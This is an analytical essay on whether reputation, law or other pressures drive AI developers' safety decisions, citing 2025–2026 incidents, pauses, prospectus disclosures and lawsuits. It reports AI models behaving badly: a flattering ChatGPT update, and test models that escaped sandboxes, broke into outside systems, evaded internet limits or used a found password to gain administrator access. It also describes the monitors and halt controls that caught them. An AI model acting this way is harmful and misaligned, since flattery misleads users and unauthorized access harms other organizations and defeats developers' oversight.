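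Elections complicate the developer's choice. Bar-Isaac and Deb found that compromise disappears from their model when the seller deals with its audiences for only two periods, because nothing holds the seller to a compromise in the second. A developer's dealings with one administration also have a fairly predictable end, but its dealings with the government usually don't. The next administration may want the safeguards back, or may distrust a supplier that gave them up easily. A developer that expects power to change hands therefore has some reason to keep safeguards that both parties could accept, if it can afford to lose the current administration's business until then.

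## What AI developers did when safety was costly

The more money or time a developer gives up to make its models safer, the more it probably expects to lose by being careless. It may fear losing customers, but also fines, lawsuits, resignations or its managers' own guilt, so a careful decision doesn't prove that it was protecting its reputation. To judge whether it was, we need to consider who could have seen the problem and how much the company had to give up to fix it.

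### Mistakes that everybody could see

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users posted screenshots of it praising terrible ideas, and within days the company began restoring the previous version. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

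Fear of ridicule is a plausible explanation for why OpenAI reversed the update. The first lawsuit blaming ChatGPT for a user's death came about four months later, so OpenAI was probably not mainly worried about the courts. But reversing the update was also easy, since OpenAI already had the old version. Milder flattery is much harder to spot in a screenshot, and the model behind the update, GPT-4o, remained available to paying users into 2026.

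OpenAI was almost as quick to revise its Pentagon agreement. A few days after announcing it, Altman said the company was adding an explicit ban on intentionally using its models to spy on Americans, and admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Customers were deleting the app at the time, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting the limits that Anthropic wanted. OpenAI kept the contract, so it probably lost little by revising it. Outsiders saw only the passages that the company chose to release and couldn't check what the new wording ruled out.

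xAI gave up something that users demonstrably wanted when X blocked Grok's sexualised images in places where they were illegal. The law explains this better than reputation does. Governments were already acting against the chatbot, and a company worried mainly about disgusted customers would have had reason to block the images everywhere.

### Pauses that customers couldn't see

None of those corrections delayed a new model. OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 are a better test because they interrupted its research, and customers couldn't see most of the failures that led to them.

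In July, OpenAI stopped its staff from using a model designed for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model had failed in ways the company's tests hadn't caught. The same month, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, OpenAI disclosed that during testing one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

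eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success.) It also adopted a stricter rule for alarms, described by Fortune (2026). If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they have to pause the training run.

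On 20 September, another OpenAI research model got past the limits on its internet access. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and people saw the alarm three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report on the Beijing news site Qianlong. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and decided not to restart that model's run. ChatGPT and the service for programmers kept working, so OpenAI lost research time but no current sales.

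The eleven-day pause was about 16% of the average gap between OpenAI's releases. The next version of its top model arrived about a week later than that average, but the gaps vary so much that this is weak evidence of the pause's effect. The changes that followed may burden OpenAI more over time than the pause did. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI ended live internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

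OpenAI had reasons besides its reputation to do all this. It acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models had also compromised parts of its own research systems, so it needed better controls even if no customer ever found out. Outsiders were also watching for a second incident after the Hugging Face break-in.

The pauses also concerned research, where nothing was yet on sale. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. It had suspected for some time that the model might reach that level, so it had probably prepared. But outsiders can't tell whether it would have delayed the launch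 if the safeguards had needed another month.

Qianlong reports that in July and August Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which models had escaped the test environment and reached real systems. Two affected companies hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, which is a guess, the reassignment costs $150 million a year, or about 0.2% of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The products those engineers would otherwise have built may have been worth much more.

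These admissions may not show that developers behave well when nobody is looking, because a company can also have a selfish reason to admit an incident. Suppose being caught hiding an incident would hurt a company ten times as much as admitting it. Hiding it is then the better choice for the company only if the chance of being caught is below 10%. When a model breaks into another company's computers, that company has its own records and many employees at the developer may know what happened, so the chance could easily exceed 10%. It would be lower for a skipped test that left no trace outside the developer's files. The public also never hears about the incidents that companies successfully hide.

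### Promising less

A company can avoid skimping either by doing more or by openly promising less.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to hold back models above certain levels of danger until it had suitable safeguards, and to pause training if necessary. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Perrigo (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, reports that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, saw little point in such promises while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also introduced the regular risk reports that METR later reviewed.

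Critics had previously accused Anthropic of loosening the policy. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, contains a complaint that the company had removed earlier commitments, including one to plan for pauses, without plainly admitting it.

Kaplan's argument is serious, because in the race models a firm that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But a purely commercial firm would make the same argument, and Anthropic could have afforded to wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at $131 billion and concludes that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. If so, fear of losing its position kept Anthropic from pausing.

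Anthropic dropped this commitment in the same week that it refused the Pentagon's terms. The refusal was expensive. By June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune. Yet Claude gained users rapidly in the month after both decisions. The refusal was better known and may have overshadowed any reaction to the dropped commitment, and many new users had probably never heard of the scaling policy. Dropping the commitment didn't stop Anthropic from becoming known as the company that stood up for safety.

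Other promises came with exceptions. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy had allowed a similar exception, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the danger would then be small.

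A developer that uses such an exception hasn't broken its word, so customers can't easily accuse it of cheating. They may also have no safer company to switch to, because the exception applies only when a competitor has already lowered its standards. If every developer had this exception, the least careful firm could set the standard for the rest.

Developers have also released models before publishing the safety reports that usually accompany them, or without publishing any. These examples are from 2025.

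| Model or product | First public release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None of its own | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 had no safety report because it wasn't a frontier model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Google called its first release experimental. When a report came late, buyers had to decide without the test results, even if the company had tested on time. At the pace of 2026, a six-week delay would cover most of a model's time as the newest in its line. Safety specialists complained about these delays, but there is little sign that customers minded.

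In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public information to score 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House had obtained from 2023 onwards. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did particularly badly on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run a copy. The average there was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and the other five averaged about 54%.

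A firm concerned only with appearances would neglect hidden work such as theft protection. But these scores can't prove that the companies neglected it, because a careful company may not want thieves to know how it protects its models.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic has more reason than most companies to protect a reputation for safety. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that the company's emphasis on safety had assured corporate buyers that its models were less risky than its competitors'. The State of AI argues that warning about existential risk had been easy for Anthropic, and even good for its brand, until it had to include the warning in a prospectus. A company can be held liable for misleading investors in a prospectus about what could go wrong.

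*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. The length is weak evidence of fear, because lawyers tend to include everything when a company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk but rarely for including an unlikely one. The incidents Anthropic admitted to are more informative. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. One used a password it found to become an administrator and then looked at somebody's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. It also conceded that its safeguards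 "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

Anthropic warned investors that it could suffer even if its own models caused no harm, because a serious incident involving any frontier AI "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry". Shared reputation hurt Chinese dairy exporters with clean records in the same way, and it gives Anthropic a reason to want its rivals to be careful. A spokesperson told City AM that the company wanted a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace its releases together.

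Ortutay adds that a large part of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small number of customers and distribution channels, and that the customers include Microsoft and SpaceX. A company of that size can employ people to examine a model and can hurt Anthropic badly by leaving. Anthropic therefore has more to fear from such a customer than from millions of subscribers, at least over faults that affect the customer's own business.

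Anthropic also warned that being careful could be bad for business. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company said extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. The company told investors that its public positions had drawn criticism from influential politicians, and that the consequences could include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company still expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out.

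Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how a developer's reputation might suffer even if customers don't think it careless. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had violated its right to free speech by retaliating against it. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The company told investors that the fight could do "significant reputational harm" however it ended, because customers might put off buying or ask for extra protection in their contracts. They might do so only to stay out of Anthropic's quarrel with the government.

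Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to people other than investors and proposes a second prospectus for the public. US law requires a prospectus to tell investors what might reduce the value of their shares, so harm to outsiders is relevant mainly when it could bring the company fines, lawsuits or lost customers. According to Nolan, Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Damage on that scale would also exceed what the company could pay.

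### A public accusation and a share price

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the charge that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision on pauses. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

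The signers included safety researchers, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and people who want AI to develop faster. This last group presumably doesn't object to speed, but they may have agreed that Anthropic says one thing and does another, or they may have already disliked the company. A customer can't easily tell from the names how many signers think a competitor would be safer. Anthropic still ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's grades, though a company can be more careful than its rivals and still be unsafe.

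Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Within a week they had fallen below $83, according to Terrats' *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by 4 December they were about 45% above that price.

The accusation may still have hurt Anthropic. An event study needs a share price from before the news and a record of how the shares normally move with the market, and neither existed. Companies selling shares for the first time also often set the price low enough to leave room for a rise, so the first-day gain doesn't show what investors thought of Anthropic's conduct.

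The later price swings are too large to show whether the statement affected the company's value. The shares fell more than 14% from the first day's close, to below the offer price, then rose more than 45% in less than two weeks. If the statement had reduced that value by 2%, or about $35 billion, nobody could have detected it. The offering also covered only about 5% of the company, judging by the 980 million shares sold and the valuation of $1.75 trillion. With so few shares available, a modest number of traders can move the price a long way.

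Most of what the statement criticized was also already public. Months earlier, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, has a duty to humanity, and SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* had predicted that the company's exclusion from military work would repel some investors and attract others. In September, Primack's *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (2026) reported, citing sources, that Anthropic was still likely to go public that year. Even a clear rise in the share price wouldn't show that investors value safety, because the buyers could be people who expect the company to abandon its caution.

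### Employees who know what happened

Employees often learn about a skipped test long before any customer could. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the Pentagon agreement, saying that surveillance and autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation. Coxon's departure from Anthropic the same year shows that a safer image doesn't protect a company from such resignations, and may even make them more likely among people who joined because of that image.

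Companies evidently worry about what former employees might say. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. The practice continued until Vox made it public, and OpenAI then released former staff from those terms within about a week.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did well in competing for staff. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, reported in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Anthropic had also kept 80% of the people it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Safety may have been part of the attraction, but so might the prospect of valuable shares in a smaller, faster-growing company. The figures also come from before Anthropic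 dropped its commitment to pause. A useful test would be whether the departure rate after February 2026 rose more among its safety researchers than among its other engineers.

If careful employees leave for a more careful firm, the careless firm is punished by the loss of their skills. But it also loses people who were willing to object, which makes its next unsafe release easier and less likely to be reported.

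Anthropic's staff also have a little formal power. Anthropic plans to issue them a special class of shares with votes on certain limited matters, and Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust that chooses most of the board. But employees who own ordinary shares in a $1.75 trillion company also have a lot to lose from a scandal, which gives them reason both to prevent one and to keep quiet about it. Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, has spoken publicly. City AM quotes him as saying, in a personal capacity, that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that commercial pressure is one reason they keep developing it.

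### How much of this was the law?

Safety reports allow a fairly clean comparison between reputational pressure and law. In 2025, criticism didn't stop developers from publishing them late. In January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act came into force. It requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, and requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover both that law and the European Union's AI Act. If developers now publish on time, the law is much of the reason.

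The California law's fines, at most $1 million per violation, are trivial for such companies. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in that much about every 15 minutes. Being officially found in violation may well hurt a developer more than the fine, and if so, the law works partly through reputation. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. At OpenAI's November rate that would be about $1.5 billion, so there the fine alone is a considerable threat.

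Lawsuits can address harms that customers have trouble seeing. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes their claims that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, while the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responded that its protections for different age groups lead the industry.

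The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began its own inquiry that summer. By October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Such an inquiry can help reputation work by revealing hidden conduct. But a deception case usually starts from something the company told people, so a developer that makes fewer specific promises about safety gives the FTC less to base a case on and customers less reason to feel cheated.

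The dates don't clearly show whether OpenAI was more worried about the law or about losing customers. It withdrew the flattering update well before any of these suits. By the time it paused training in August and September 2026, Florida had sued and the FTC's inquiry was probably under way, so legal and commercial concerns might both have favored a pause.

OpenAI doesn't seem to think that existing incentives are enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's policy paper on cyber defence went further and asked for "government interventions that shift incentives". Established companies sometimes favour rules because their smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Still, a company that expected its customers to punish it for rushing would have less need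 to ask governments to discourage it.

### Two ways to read the record

On one interpretation, developers protect a valuable reputation even when doing so requires sacrifices. OpenAI gave up research time over failures that had not affected any customer, and Anthropic told two companies about intrusions the companies hadn't noticed. Anthropic also gave up military work and accepted a dispute with the government. A company that cared only about next quarter's sales would be unlikely to do any of this.

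Another interpretation is that developers protect their reputations only where failure is visible. OpenAI corrected a chatbot that people were mocking and a contract that people were protesting, and xAI acted when governments did. Meanwhile, developers published safety reports late and weakened commitments that few customers had read. The hacking incidents also fit this interpretation, because they left traces on other people's computers.

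The second reading fits decisions about releasing models better, provided "visible" includes what employees, rivals, regulators and the owners of hacked computers might reveal. The developers' conduct suggests that they worry about these disclosures too. The first reading may still be right about some of the people involved, since a manager can stop a dangerous training run simply because they fear what the model might do.

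Telling the two apart would require cases in which a developer found a serious danger, knew that outsiders were unlikely to discover it, and had to choose between fixing it and launching on time. Hardly any such cases are public, because a company that chose to launch would have no reason to disclose it. The state attorneys general and the FTC may find some in the documents they obtain.
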